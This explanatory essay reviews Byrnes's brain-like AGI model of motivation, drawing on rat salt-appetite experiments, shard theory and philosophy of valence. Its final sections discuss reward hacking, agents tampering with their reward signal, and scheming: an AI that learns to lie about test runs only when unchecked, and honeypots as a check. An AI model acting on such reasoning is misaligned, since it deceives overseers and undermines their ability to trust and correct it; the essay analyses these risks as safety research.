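Byrnes thinks a change in bodily state can alter an animal's choices in two ways. One is by changing the valence guess. Feelings of thirst are part of the valence predictor's context, so a rat that drinks sugar water while thirsty can learn that this combination is good. Later, when it is thirsty and thinks of pressing the lever for sugar water, the valence guess is high, the innate circuits defer to it, and the rat presses.

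The other way leaves the learned predictions unchanged, so the salt lever triggers the same prediction of tasting salt whether or not the rat needs any. The innate circuits give this prediction a negative valence when the body has enough salt and a positive one when it doesn't. Salt deficiency can kill, so it makes sense for evolution to have supplied this rule in advance. Robinson and Berridge give the example of wild elephants in Kenya, which reportedly follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to a cave in the volcano where they have chewed salty rock.

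Byrnes thinks neither pathway was available to the inexperienced rats in the thirst experiment. Their valence guess had no relevant training, and thinking about the lever didn't produce a strong enough prediction of drinking. The innate circuits could have responded to thirst combined with an expected drink. The cortex had learned that the lever led to a drink, but this information never reached those circuits in a usable form.

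His explanation of the two-door experiment is that the rats often tasted salt water in the cage, so being there, and perhaps looking at the door, was enough to trigger a weak prediction of salt. When they needed salt, their innate circuits responded to that prediction with a positive valence, which applied to whatever the rats were thinking of doing. Pressing the lever was an obvious thing to think of, so they did it, regardless of what the lever had produced before.

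A known effect called Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer could explain the result equally well. As Dayan and Berridge describe it, a cue for a reward can make an animal work harder even at an action it has never performed in the presence of that cue. If the cage acted as the cue, it would make the rats work harder whether or not the brain contains an innate switch.

Byrnes uses similar reasoning to explain why rats nibble a lever that does nothing. In nature, salt water gets into a rat's mouth because the rat is drinking it. So when a rat expects something good within moments, it usually makes sense for it to continue with its current thought. In the experiment, the salt water arrived regardless of what the rat did, and the rat happened to be attending to the lever.

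Some rats typically approach a cue for food, while others go to the place where the food arrives. Robinson and Berridge had sorted three-quarters of their rats into these two types, using sugar pellets delivered to a dish. Both types went to the salt lever equally. This fits Byrnes's explanation, because the salt arrived directly in the mouth and there was no dish to approach. But the explanation is loose enough that it could have fitted other behavior too.

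If merely thinking about salt triggers a positive valence, a salt-starved rat might just sit still and imagine salt. In his early account, Byrnes proposed that innate circuits prevent this by rewarding an increase in the expectation of salt, so that a rat gains by turning an idle thought into a plan. He later decided that this probably didn't apply to the lever experiment, though he still thought it right in other contexts. His model also guards against idle imagining by correcting the salt predictor each time the rat imagines salt and tastes none, which makes the predictor less likely to respond to imagination alone.

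### Mild salt hunger earlier in life

Byrnes also considers an explanation that needs no innate response to the salt prediction. The rats may have been slightly short of salt now and then, and some of their food must have tasted slightly salty. Their valence predictor could have learned from this that salty things are good when the body lacks salt. The salt result would then be another case of incentive learning before the experiment, as with weak sugar water.

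He doesn't favor this explanation but thinks it is worth testing. Zhang and colleagues point out that laboratory animals eat plenty of salt and almost never become deficient, which is a reason to doubt the explanation.

The sugar-water experiments also count against it. The rats had drunk plain water thousands of times when thirsty, yet this experience didn't carry over to strong sugar water. It would be odd if a few bites of slightly salty food, eaten during barely noticeable shortages, carried over to a solution three times as salty as the sea. The rats would also have had to rely on this faint experience despite dozens of recent, disgusting mouthfuls of the solution. Still, animals may generalize more readily about salt than about sugar, so an experiment that controlled the rats' salt intake from birth would be useful.

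### Whether visceral predictions fade faster

Byrnes thinks the main difference between the salt and thirst experiments is probably time. He proposes that visceral predictions weaken sharply when a delay, a distraction or an extra step comes before the event, while the valence guess extends much further ahead. If each step back from a drink multiplied the visceral prediction by 0.5 and the valence guess by 0.95, then five steps back the visceral prediction would be at about 3% of its original strength and the valence guess at about 77%.

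This explains the lever and flap results well. The rat opens the flap just before eating, so it predicts the taste, and its innate circuits can respond to that predicted taste according to how hungry it is now. Pressing the lever comes earlier and depends on a guess about valence that the rat learned in its previous state.

The salt lever is less straightforward because it appeared eight seconds before the salt, and a rat can surely walk from a lever to a food tray in less time than that. Byrnes answers that the sound was still playing when the salt arrived, so the rat learned to predict salt at the end of the eight seconds and then generalized to the moment the sound began. On this view, whether the same cue lasts until the outcome matters more than the number of seconds.

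The timing of the rats' facial reactions fits the idea that the taste prediction grew stronger as the salt came closer. More than 80% of the salt-starved rats made facial movements of pleasure in response to the lever before tasting any salt, and these came near the end of the lever's appearance. But the rats approached the lever as soon as it appeared, so if a salt prediction caused the approach, it must have been strong enough to do so about eight seconds before the salt arrived.

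Byrnes also uses Dickinson's story about a holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and threw up. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. Byrnes explains that the distant prospect of watermelon still had a positive valence guess, and only the immediate prospect triggered a prediction of nausea. Gagging then trained the valence guess, so he wouldn't have set off for watermelon again.

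Dayan and Berridge's account suggests a different explanation, in which a prediction can lose its detail, so that an animal expects "tasty food" without expecting a particular taste. They call this defocusing, and use watermelon as an example themselves. Someone who sets off with a vague idea of something juicy might feel no aversion until the actual taste comes to mind. Vividly imagining the taste at home could distinguish the two explanations, since it should cause nausea if vagueness is the problem but have little effect if distance is.

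In January 2026, Byrnes wrote that he had oversimplified. After Dickinson gagged, even the distant idea of eating watermelon would probably have made his stomach churn, which is a visceral reaction. Byrnes suggests the brain may have several nausea predictors with different sensitivities, and that eating the watermelon let one set train another. Alternatively, the predictors may have learned first from signals that only real experience activates, such as certain smells, and later from signals that imagination can also activate. He still thinks valence reaches further than visceral predictions.

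The correction matters more than he acknowledges. The watermelon stall was equally far away before and after the gagging, but the distance at which the visceral prediction worked had changed. So a visceral prediction may be weak because the animal hasn't learned it yet, rather than because it can't work at that distance. Drinking sugar water while thirsty might also have strengthened a visceral prediction, in which case incentive learning wouldn't be limited to the valence guess.

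A reader of Byrnes's account also noted that "fading with delay" can mean several things. A salt predictor might learn about early steps more slowly but eventually learn them fully. It might never respond strongly to them, however long the training. Or it might be too small a circuit to recognize that a complicated plan leads to salt. Only the first possibility implies that more training would make lever pressing respond directly to need.

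With extra training, rats also often keep pressing a lever even when they no longer want what it produces. Byrnes explains this as positive valence spreading from the outcome to the action, so that the rat can press without thinking about the food. Dayan and Berridge think defocusing could instead explain some of these cases, because a rat that expects only "tasty food" won't be put off when one particular food loses its value.

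### An experiment that could separate the accounts

The salt and thirst experiments differ in two ways. The salt experiments used a cue that lasted until the outcome, while the thirst experiments used an action followed by a walk. A better comparison would keep the need for salt the same and vary these features separately. In one condition, pressing a lever would immediately squirt salt water into the rat's mouth. In another, a cue would come on briefly and the salt would arrive ten seconds after it ended. The rats would then be made to need salt for the first time and tested without tasting any.

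| Explanation | Action followed by salt at once | Cue followed by a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral predictions fade with delay | Changes at once | Changes little |
| Cues and actions use different mechanisms | Doesn't change until the rat tastes salt | Changes at once |
| Rats generalize from mild salt hunger | Changes at once | Changes at once |

If the third explanation is right, the results should also depend on the rats' earlier diet. Rats that had always had plenty of salt should show little or no change in either condition. The uncertainty account makes less definite predictions, because a gap and an action could each add uncertainty, and nobody has specified how much.

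Rats don't willingly work for very salty water, so the researchers would have to train thirsty rats with a weaker solution, as Dickinson and Nicholas did. The researchers would also need a second lever that delivered plain water just as quickly. If the need for salt increased pressing on both levers equally, it would have produced only general excitement, as in the experiment with the two doors.

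Dayan and Berridge also suggest testing the brain circuit by interfering with the signals from the prefrontal cortex to the dopamine neurons and seeing whether a salt cue still becomes attractive at once. If it did, that would count against an explanation that depends on those signals.

Recent studies have mostly examined how rats respond to salt once they taste it. Verharen and colleagues found that salt normally reduced dopamine neurons' activity below baseline, but in salt-starved rats it produced bigger peaks than sugar had. A recent procedure separates seeking salt from consuming it by testing whether rats return to a place where they previously found salt. None of this work addresses how far in advance a prediction of salt can affect a rat's choices, and no published experiment appears to have varied delay and type of behavior separately in rats needing salt for the first time.

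## Where an agent's motivation comes from

A boy who liked mushrooms ate some at a restaurant, and later that day his family drove along winding mountain roads. He got carsick and threw up, and from then on he hated mushrooms. His sibling told this story in reply to one of Byrnes's posts.

Someone who gets carsick after eating mushrooms may develop an aversion to them. Carsickness caused the aversion, but the car ride is long over, and a learned link between mushrooms and disgust now sustains it. The aversion is also about mushrooms, even though the car ride caused the sickness. What formed a motive, what sustains it and what it is about are therefore separate questions. In disputes over where motivation comes from, people often answer one of them and assume they have answered all three.

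### Byrnes's case for innate sources

In his overview, *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, Byrnes holds that all human motives, even desires for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives. He doesn't think genes contain a concept of justice any more than a concept of golf, so people have to learn to want justice, much as he learned to want prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake.

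Byrnes's main argument is a regress. He imagines somebody on a hunger strike for freedom and asks why this person cares about freedom rather than about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If the answer is that freedom leads to something else, he asks why they care about that. The questions have to stop at something that just feels good or bad, and Byrnes thinks this feeling must come from an innate drive.

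The argument confuses a chain of reasons with a chain of causes. Freedom may well be the last reason the striker can give, but the causes go back through the striker's life to whatever first made freedom feel good. Innate circuits are plausibly the first of those causes, but they needn't be among the striker's reasons. The boy's reason for refusing mushrooms is that they're disgusting, but a car ride caused him to find them disgusting.

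Byrnes also cites work on rodents. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression, and they have been just as successful at finding such groups for parenting and sociability. This is good evidence against the idea that innate circuits supply only base urges. It is weaker evidence that they supply a desire for justice, since a mouse caring for its pups is very different from a person starving for a principle. Byrnes fully expects to find similar cells in humans.

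Byrnes then appeals to a rule credited to the philosopher David Hume, that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. He argues that without innate circuits, the cortex could only learn to predict its sensory input, which would give it an "is" but no "ought". He admits that not everyone accepts the rule. Even if the rule is correct, it applies to logical inferences, whereas coming to want something is an event in a brain. A head injury that made somebody crave salt would not break any rule of logic. The argument is stronger as a point about training. If a circuit learns only from prediction errors, nothing in its training favors pleasant outcomes over unpleasant ones.

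### What zero reward does to an agent

Byrnes says that if MuZero's reward were always zero, the program would produce random outputs forever and wouldn't start fighting for justice. The argument is convincing about how motives form, because without reward, discounting shrinks the critic's arbitrary initial values towards zero, and no action looks better than another.

The result changes if the zeros begin after the agent has learned something:

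| Agent | What happens when reward becomes zero | Effect on what it has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Language model in ordinary use | Nothing, because it has stopped learning | None |
| Language model still training with GRPO | Every answer scores 0, so every advantage is 0 | None from the reward |
| Textbook critic, still learning, with γ = 0.9 | Values of 10 shrink to about 3.5 after ten rounds | Fades |
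| Byrnes's circuit with no overrides | The predictor gets its own output back as correct | Persists, apart from drift |

The last row makes it harder to extend the zero-reward argument beyond how motives form. In Byrnes's model, sending no override is different from sending an override of zero, so a motive could outlast the drive that created it for as long as the innate circuits sent no correction.

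He gives the example of his first smartphone. At first he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter, but after a while he was taking it out with no idea why, because reaching for it had acquired a positive valence of its own. He also thinks that a future AI would need an innate curiosity drive early in training but could probably do without one later, once it had learned that looking for surprises helps with tasks such as inventing a better solar cell.

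Language models are a further complication because they learn to predict huge amounts of text before receiving any reward. One of Byrnes's readers suggested building an agent around such a model, and that agent might have some goals from the start. Byrnes thinks language models differ too much from brains to be evidence about brain-like AI. He may be right, but MuZero also differs from a brain in many ways, so by the same reasoning it can't be strong evidence either.

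*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values are mainly concepts that the cortex learns through language, without reward, and stores in webs of association. Low-level reward signals then link these concepts to behavior. The essay describes itself as well ahead of the science and almost certainly wrong in many respects. If its main idea is right, though, people get the content of an idea like freedom mostly from language, and reward explains why they act on it.

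It's also unclear which part of the brain innate motivation comes from. A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from the way the cortex is organized rather than from the hypothalamus and brainstem. He replied that it's a little arbitrary which side to assign an important connection between these regions to, but that in every example he had seen, it made more sense to assign it to the hypothalamus and brainstem. This objection is a bigger problem for the claim about which part of the brain supplies motives than for the idea that motives start from something unlearned.

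### Evolved reward functions

If motivation starts with innate reward, we still need to explain why animals have the innate rewards they do. Researchers have studied this with simulated evolution since at least 1991, when David Ackley and Michael Littman combined evolution with learning. In these simulations, an agent typically inherits a reward function, learns from it during its lifetime, and passes it on if it survives long enough to reproduce.

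The best reward function can reward more than what evolution selects for. Imagine an animal that can open a nut only by picking up a stone and then hitting the nut with it, and that does each step by chance about once in 20 tries. If eating is its only reward, it needs about 400 tries to get its first nut. If handling stones is slightly rewarding too, it learns to pick them up after about 20 tries and to use them after about 20 more. Animals with this extra reward will eat more, even though handling stones doesn't itself provide food.

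Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that a range of reward functions can do better than the natural one for a task, even in simple problems. They proposed that evolution should produce rewards that are right in most environments, and that each individual then learns the values that suit its own environment.

Their method chose reward functions centrally, which nature can't do. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) removes this central selection. Its agents search for food in a simulated world with two-dimensional physics. Each agent's chances of dying and of having a child depend only on its own age and energy, so the population can grow or shrink. Reward functions that help the population grow should then spread without anyone comparing their scores.

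Another kind of simulation evolves a single reward network shared by a group of agents, selecting it by the group's total return. Each agent has its own network for choosing actions, whose success is measured by that agent's reward. In this setup, evolution can favor an innate reward for helping others, so a motive that comes from innate circuits need not be selfish.

These simulations show the difference between the cause of a motive and its aim. An agent that has learned to handle stones isn't trying to leave descendants, even though it inherited its reward because that reward helped its ancestors reproduce. The simulations are too simple to show how anyone comes to care about justice.

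### Learned values that don't aim at reward

Shard theory, proposed by the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, makes a parallel claim that reward creates an agent's values, but those values are usually about something other than reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts form a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts.

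In an example from shard theory, a baby who enjoys juice learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, and later to work out where it might be. The baby's juice "shard", a learned influence on its decisions, can then make it more likely to choose plans that lead to juice, while other shards raise or lower that likelihood.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because rewards update a network's cognition. If a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, each press strengthens the computations the AI was running at the time, which were mostly about trash. Turner sees no reason why the AI should want to press the button once it works out what the button does, because pressing it would only make the AI more likely to press it again, and less trash would get put away.

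Selecting for agents that get a lot of reward does not necessarily produce agents that want reward, although a common reply is that it must. Turner points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes with it in training. For example, if the goal in training is always the only red object around, agents that want red objects get just as much reward as agents that want reward.

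Some mathematical results guarantee that a learner that tries everything will end up with the behavior that has the highest return. These results seem to count against Turner's view. He answers that, if they applied to people, a learning algorithm could force anyone to become an addict. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world gives a reward of 1,000 after 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 370 now, more than the reward of 10 from a nearby pizza. But a person who has never taken the drug hasn't learned that value, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

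Byrnes makes a similar point from his own case. He has never tried cocaine and is mostly indifferent to the idea, though he is confident it would give him very intense feelings. Reading papers on how cocaine affects dopamine hasn't changed that. If people judged plans by the reward they expected to get, reading those papers should have made him want to try it.

According to *shard theory is it true for humans*, shard theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but the theory leaves out top-down influences on what people learn to value. Expecting a wine to taste good, for example, makes it taste better. Twin studies also suggest that political attitudes are partly heritable, which is an objection to Pope and Turner's description of the innate reward circuitry as crude.

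Defenders of shard theory reply that mathematical ability is heritable too, and that nobody thinks the genome contains mathematics. Genes could affect how quickly parts of the brain learn, or how their neurons are first connected. This answer is reasonable, but it also lets genes influence values in many ways without a separate innate drive for each. The theory would be easier to test if it defined a shard in terms of neurons, and readers have asked for a mathematical description.

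### When reward itself becomes the goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a very different conclusion by starting with a different kind of agent, an advanced planner that tries to infer what its rewards are for. If people send it a large reward because something in the world is satisfactory, it may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. They argue that, given a few assumptions, no observation can refute this conclusion, so the agent has an incentive to interfere with how it gets its reward.

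A little probability shows why more training doesn't help. Let A be the hypothesis that rewards are for clean floors, and B the hypothesis that the reward signal itself is the goal. By Bayes' rule,

odds of A after training = odds of A before × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

If the reward signal has always come with a clean floor, both hypotheses fit the data equally well and the likelihood ratio is 1. An agent that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of clean floors still has those odds after a million rewards. A reward sent by mistake for a dirty floor would be evidence for B.

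What any learner comes to want depends on how it divides up the world, as well as on the rewards it gets. Suppose three agents have eaten pizza with friends many times and got a reward of 4 every time. One sorts its evenings by whether there was pizza, one by whether there were friends, and one by whether its reward signal was high. All three have learned a value of 4 and have no error left to correct. If they can then choose between pizza alone, friends without pizza, and a switch that turns on the reward signal directly, each will choose differently, even though their past rewards were identical. This can happen because a reward is only a number at a given moment and doesn't include any information about what earned it.

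Byrnes and Turner expect an agent to acquire goals in the order in which it acquires concepts. In Byrnes's model, the thought that is active when the reward comes gets the credit, and the first concept that predicts reward well tends to keep it, as in blocking. Children know about pizza and friends years before they hear of the brain's reward circuits, so that is what they mostly come to want. (The process can misfire. Byrnes retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love, but was coming down with the flu.)

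Cohen and colleagues instead imagine an agent that keeps considering every goal that fits its data, even goals it thought of late. The two sides therefore disagree more about what kind of learner an advanced AI will be than about reward. Turner agrees that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes reward, would pursue reward above all, but he aimed his argument mainly at methods such as PPO, which don't search through possible futures before acting. One critic objects that any really capable agent will plan ahead with a model of the world, as people do for important decisions, and that such agents will optimize for reward.

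Planning ahead isn't enough to make an agent pursue reward, however. The agent would also need a concept of its reward process and a habit of choosing plans by their effect on that process. In Byrnes's model, people plan constantly but judge each plan by its current valence, not by a forecast of later reward signals. MuZero does compare sequences of moves by predicted reward, but when it plays chess, its model doesn't represent the computer that issues the reward.

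Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument. In 2022 he thought an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But language models have already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did then, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

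He also concedes that people care about their own experience to some extent. If people had to choose between pizza without any pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza, he thinks most would take the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

### Desire as reward, and what valence is about

Philosophers have debated these questions in terms of desire. Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly ground desire in the brain's reward system. Such a theory is attractive because it explains the desires of a hungry rat and a political prisoner by the same basic mechanism. But it has to include both the reward signal and what each agent represents as rewarding, because the three pizza eaters had the same signal and wanted different things.

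In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) uses "valence" for the pleasant or unpleasant part of any feeling, desire or mood, and compares two theories of it. According to imperativism, valence is a command about an experience, either "more of this!" or "less of this!" According to evaluativism, which he defends, valence represents how good or bad something is for the animal. He compares this representation to the rough sense of how many things are in view, which people and many animals have without counting.

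Some philosophers and scientists think that valence is the basis of all decisions. If they are right, these theories have different implications for what people want. If valence is a command to get more of an experience, people only ever act to secure experiences for themselves, so a hunger striker refuses food for the sake of a feeling. If valence represents value, the striker can want freedom itself.

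Carruthers argues that a command should show up in or near the brain areas that plan movements or keep goals active. Positive valence instead involves mainly the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes, and negative valence involves mainly the amygdala, the insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. He also thinks that commands are unnecessary for explaining how people learn. If an apple tastes better than expected, the only change needed is a small increase in the stored value of apples.

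Carruthers points out that people stare at a gruesome accident although the sight is horrible. If the unpleasantness were a command for less of that experience, as imperativists hold, it should make them look away. This argument isn't decisive, since an imperativist could say that curiosity involves a stronger command to keep looking. Imperativists offer moods as a counterexample to Carruthers's view, because a depressed person may feel bad about nothing in particular. He replies that the feeling is about the whole world, which seems flat to someone who is depressed.

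He can accept most of Byrnes's claims about the origins of motivation. In his account, natural selection fixed the value of some things, such as drinking when thirsty, and other things gain value by predicting them. For humans, he also counts signs of liking or admiration from the community as innately valuable. Goals can gain value through learning too, so a desire for freedom could begin with other people's admiration and still be about freedom.

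### The hunger striker

Someone on a hunger strike might say that their wish to eat comes from innate drives, while their wish for freedom comes from reason or their best self. Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur turned brain theorist, similarly associates the cortex, which learns, with people's better aims and the "old brain" with their urges.

This view is stronger than Byrnes's criticism suggests. The hypothalamus can't represent freedom, and only the learned part of the brain can foresee what a hunger strike might achieve. Even in Byrnes's model, the learned part supplies nearly all the information whenever the innate circuits defer to it. But foresight can serve any goal, so it doesn't explain why the striker uses it to pursue freedom rather than food.

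Byrnes thinks that innate drives lie behind both the hunger striker's wish to eat and the wish for freedom, and that the two compete much as hunger and sleepiness do in a tired person who hasn't eaten. He accepts that the competition is uneven, because planning supports the wish for freedom far more. The striker may make a public promise or arrange for friends to take the food away, while people hardly ever take such steps to satisfy their hunger.

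His explanation is that these plans require people to think about themselves, which is closely tied to thinking about how they look to others. Those thoughts bring up pride and other social feelings, so social drives gain an advantage whenever people plan their own future behavior. He has reworked this passage three times since October 2025. The explanation fits a public protest better than a sacrifice nobody will hear about, though an imagined audience may have some of the same effect.

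How the striker thinks of the choice also matters, because valence attaches to thoughts, and the same act can be thought of in several ways. "Eating some bread" might have a valence of +6 and "giving up in front of the others" a valence of −8. The striker holds out as long as the second thought keeps replacing the first. As hunger grows, the striker may find it hard to think of anything but bread.

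The accounts answer the three questions about the wish for freedom as follows:

| Account | What formed it | What sustains it | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Innate drives, probably social ones | A learned valence that innate circuits accept | The learned concept of freedom |
| Hawkins | The learned cortex | The learned cortex | Freedom |
| Shard theory | Rewards for earlier thoughts and actions | A shard that is active in this context | Freedom |
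| *Computational anatomy of human values* | Language, with reward binding the concept to behavior | Associations and valence in the cortex | A concept learned through language |
| Carruthers | Links to innately valuable things, such as admiration | A stored value | The value of freedom |
| Imperativism | The same kinds of learning | A command for more of an experience | The striker's own experience |
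| A planner like that of Cohen and colleagues | Inference about what rewards are for | Expected reward | Possibly the reward itself |

One way to test the last column is to offer the striker a pill that gives the lasting feeling of having won, while everyone stays in prison. Many strikers would surely refuse it. The choice resembles the one in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably prefers getting reward with the task left undone to having the task done without getting reward.

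The strikers probably refuse the pill because the thought of taking it feels bad. In Byrnes's model this must be true, since a thought with a positive valence would have kept going. A hedonist could offer this as an explanation, but it shows only that a present feeling caused the refusal. If strikers were choosing for the sake of future feelings, they would compare a lifetime of satisfaction with a moment of guilt and take the pill.

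### Why neither subsystem is an agent

Byrnes prefers to think of the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem as two connected gears in one machine. He thinks it is a mistake to see them as rivals with their own goals, as the hunger strike might suggest. The Learning Subsystem can't keep a thought going without the Steering Subsystem's approval, and the Steering Subsystem has fixed rules but no understanding of the world and no plans.

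Byrnes illustrates this with a person who thinks of having surgery to change their own Steering Subsystem. The innate circuits receive only a scorecard for this thought, and the scores might well add up to strong approval. Byrnes says that both subsystems produced the decision, so seeing it as one outwitting the other misses his point.

However, the parts of a brain don't always work together. When a boss once yelled at Byrnes, he badly wanted not to cry, but the output of his Thought Assessors favored crying, and he cried. He says the part that produces thoughts and the part that scores them were working against each other because they learn from different signals. So a brain can contain real conflict even if none of its parts has both the knowledge and the goals that an agent needs.

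### One value signal or several

A reader proposed to Byrnes that the brain has several separate value systems, such as an old one that rewards sugar and a later one that rewards social status, and that an AI could learn human values from the "higher" systems alone. Byrnes replied that a person deciding between the couch and the gym has to do one or the other, so the brain must somehow weigh all the considerations against each other. A single overall signal is the only solution he has heard that makes sense to him. He suspects that even a bacterium that seeks food and avoids toxins combines the two into one measure of how well things are going.

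A single signal doesn't have to let one drive take over. Suppose an animal has ten hours to divide between eating and gaining status. If its reward is 2 for each hour of eating and 1 for each hour of status, it should eat all day. Byrnes suggests using logarithms instead, so that each drive has diminishing returns:

reward = log(eating) + log(status)

If the value of each activity is the natural logarithm of the hours spent on it, nine hours of eating and one of pursuing status are worth about 2.2 in total, while five hours of each are worth about 3.2. The animal does best by dividing its time equally.

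Carruthers also thinks that good and bad must be comparable, but he would call valence a common scale rather than a common currency. Largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, so the brain may not place them on a single line from bad to good. The reward bases model has a similar structure, in that it predicts each kind of reward separately and needs a total only for choosing.

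The brain could also choose without adding anything up. Byrnes quotes Stephan Guyenet's description of the lamprey, a primitive fish. Each region of the outer layer of its forebrain promotes one behavior, such as tracking prey or fleeing. The striatum blocks all the regions by default and lets one use the muscles when its signal becomes strong enough. Pope and Turner's shards, which bid for plans, seem to work in much the same way. Such a contest still needs a common scale for comparing the strength of bids, even if it never produces a total.

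Adding and bidding can lead to different choices. Suppose one option satisfies two drives at 4 each, and another satisfies a single drive at 6. An animal that adds will choose the first option, which totals 8, while an animal that follows its strongest single bid will choose the second. Researchers could offer animals this kind of choice to test which rule they follow, provided that they first measured how much each animal wanted each part on its own.

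## What the arbitration rule means for the safety of AI agents

An innate signal that can overrule learned values could make an AI agent safer by correcting it when it learns to pursue the wrong goals. However, the correction happens only when the signal is triggered, and it moves the learned values towards the designer's reward function, which may not match what the designer wanted. An agent that can plan might also find a way to avoid the correction.

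Byrnes studies this problem in brain-like AGI, his term for a future AI that could invent technologies and run complex projects using algorithms like the brain's. Programmers would write its Steering Subsystem, including the reward function that determines when valence goes into override mode.

*The technical alignment problem*, a post last revised in January 2026, distinguishes two failures. Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, happens when the reward function rewards something the designer didn't intend. Goal misgeneralization happens when the value function doesn't match the reward function. Even a perfect override could fix only goal misgeneralization.

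### A critic that is wrong between overrides

Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot in an office where every drink can left lying around is empty. A supervisor's rating each evening supplies the override, and the critic learns to assign a value of +3 to putting cans in the recycling. The company then sells the robot to a family with a fridge full of lemonade. Emptying the fridge into the recycling fits what the robot has learned to value. No override comes while it works, so the switch uses the +3 as the correct value.

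That evening the family gives a rating of −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic's value falls to 2.2, and it becomes negative only after the fifth such rating. A higher learning rate would make the value fall faster, but it wouldn't prevent the first empty fridge. The textbook sum has the same weakness. This matters little for lemonade, but some of an advanced AI's mistakes might be irreversible.

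Byrnes points out that a capable AI will think of things it has never tried, such as a new invention, killing its operator, or hacking its own reward signal. Its value function can score these ideas only by matching parts of them to older thoughts. Its scores are therefore least reliable for new ideas, which are also what would make the AI useful.

New knowledge can also change what an old goal means. An AI might at first want to do what its owner wants, then learn that people want contradictory things. Byrnes imagines an AI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and stops valuing human lives above rocks, with no sign of the coming change in its earlier behavior.

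A mistaken prediction can prevent the override from happening. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a fear of spiders, which can survive thousands of encounters with harmless ones because the innate circuit treats the learned alarm as correct. A designer could add a rule that resets long-lasting alarms, and Byrnes thinks a rule like this cured David Burns on his ladder. But the designer would have to know in advance which kinds of false prediction need such a rule.

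### An override the agent can trigger without doing the task

Many programs have found ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. Byrnes mentions one that learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game. In the racing game Coast Runners, a boat collected points by spinning in circles. An evolutionary search for image classifiers produced one that inferred the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. An override based on the same scores would have counted these tricks as successes.

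*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) shows mathematically how hard this is to rule out. A proxy reward is hackable if an agent can increase it by changing its behavior in a way that lowers the true reward. Suppose the robot's designer wants a clean office but can reward only what the supervisor sees:

| Behavior | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the whole office | 10 | 10 |
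| Clean only the visible half | 5 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean everything on 70% of days and nothing on the rest | 7 | 7 |

The proxy is unsafe, even though it ranks the first three behaviors in the same order as the true reward. A robot that switches from the last behavior to the second raises its proxy reward from 7 to 8 but lowers its true reward from 7 to 5. When an agent can mix its behaviors in any proportion, two rewards that really differ can avoid this problem only if one of them is constant. Limiting the agent to a fixed list of behaviors can make a proxy safe. The theorem guarantees that a hack exists, but a learning agent may not find it.

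In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) argues that behaviorist rewards will eventually lead capable agents to scheme, meaning to pretend to cooperate while secretly looking for chances to do serious harm. He calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on what the agent does or on the state of the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. Almost all the rewards researchers use are of this kind, including points in a game and human ratings of a chatbot's answers.

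Suppose an AI sometimes reports software tests that it never ran. A false report brings −10 if somebody checks it and +2 if nobody does, and people check 90% of reports. A critic with a single concept of false reports would value them at

0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 2 = −8.8

and the AI would avoid them. A critic that distinguishes two kinds would learn −10 for false reports that people catch and +2 for those they miss. More checking would make the AI less confident of getting away with it, but wouldn't make getting away with it seem bad. Byrnes thinks a capable AI would easily learn such a distinction, since a program can already learn that Pac-Man's ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

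Developers can set traps called honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes recommends them as a check but doubts that they change what an AI wants. For example, a prisoner punished for several escape attempts will still leave if the guards are gone and the door is open. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prisoner wanted freedom before he was punished, whereas an AI might learn to dislike cheating before it ever benefits from it. Byrnes replies that an AI can learn to follow rules only by sometimes breaking them, and that its overseers will miss some violations.

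One commenter objected that AI overseers don't need to be perfect, only good enough that the AI can't systematically exploit them. The commenter also noted that rewards cover a limited period, so training should encourage a secret bid for power only if it pays off within that period. Byrnes answered that people plan far beyond the rewards they have experienced, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a career plan for the next 30 years. As for the overseers, his argument is about what the AI would want, not whether it would get the chance to act. These answers are reasonable, but they give more support to the commenter's milder conclusion, that scheming might happen, than to Byrnes's view that such rewards are doomed.

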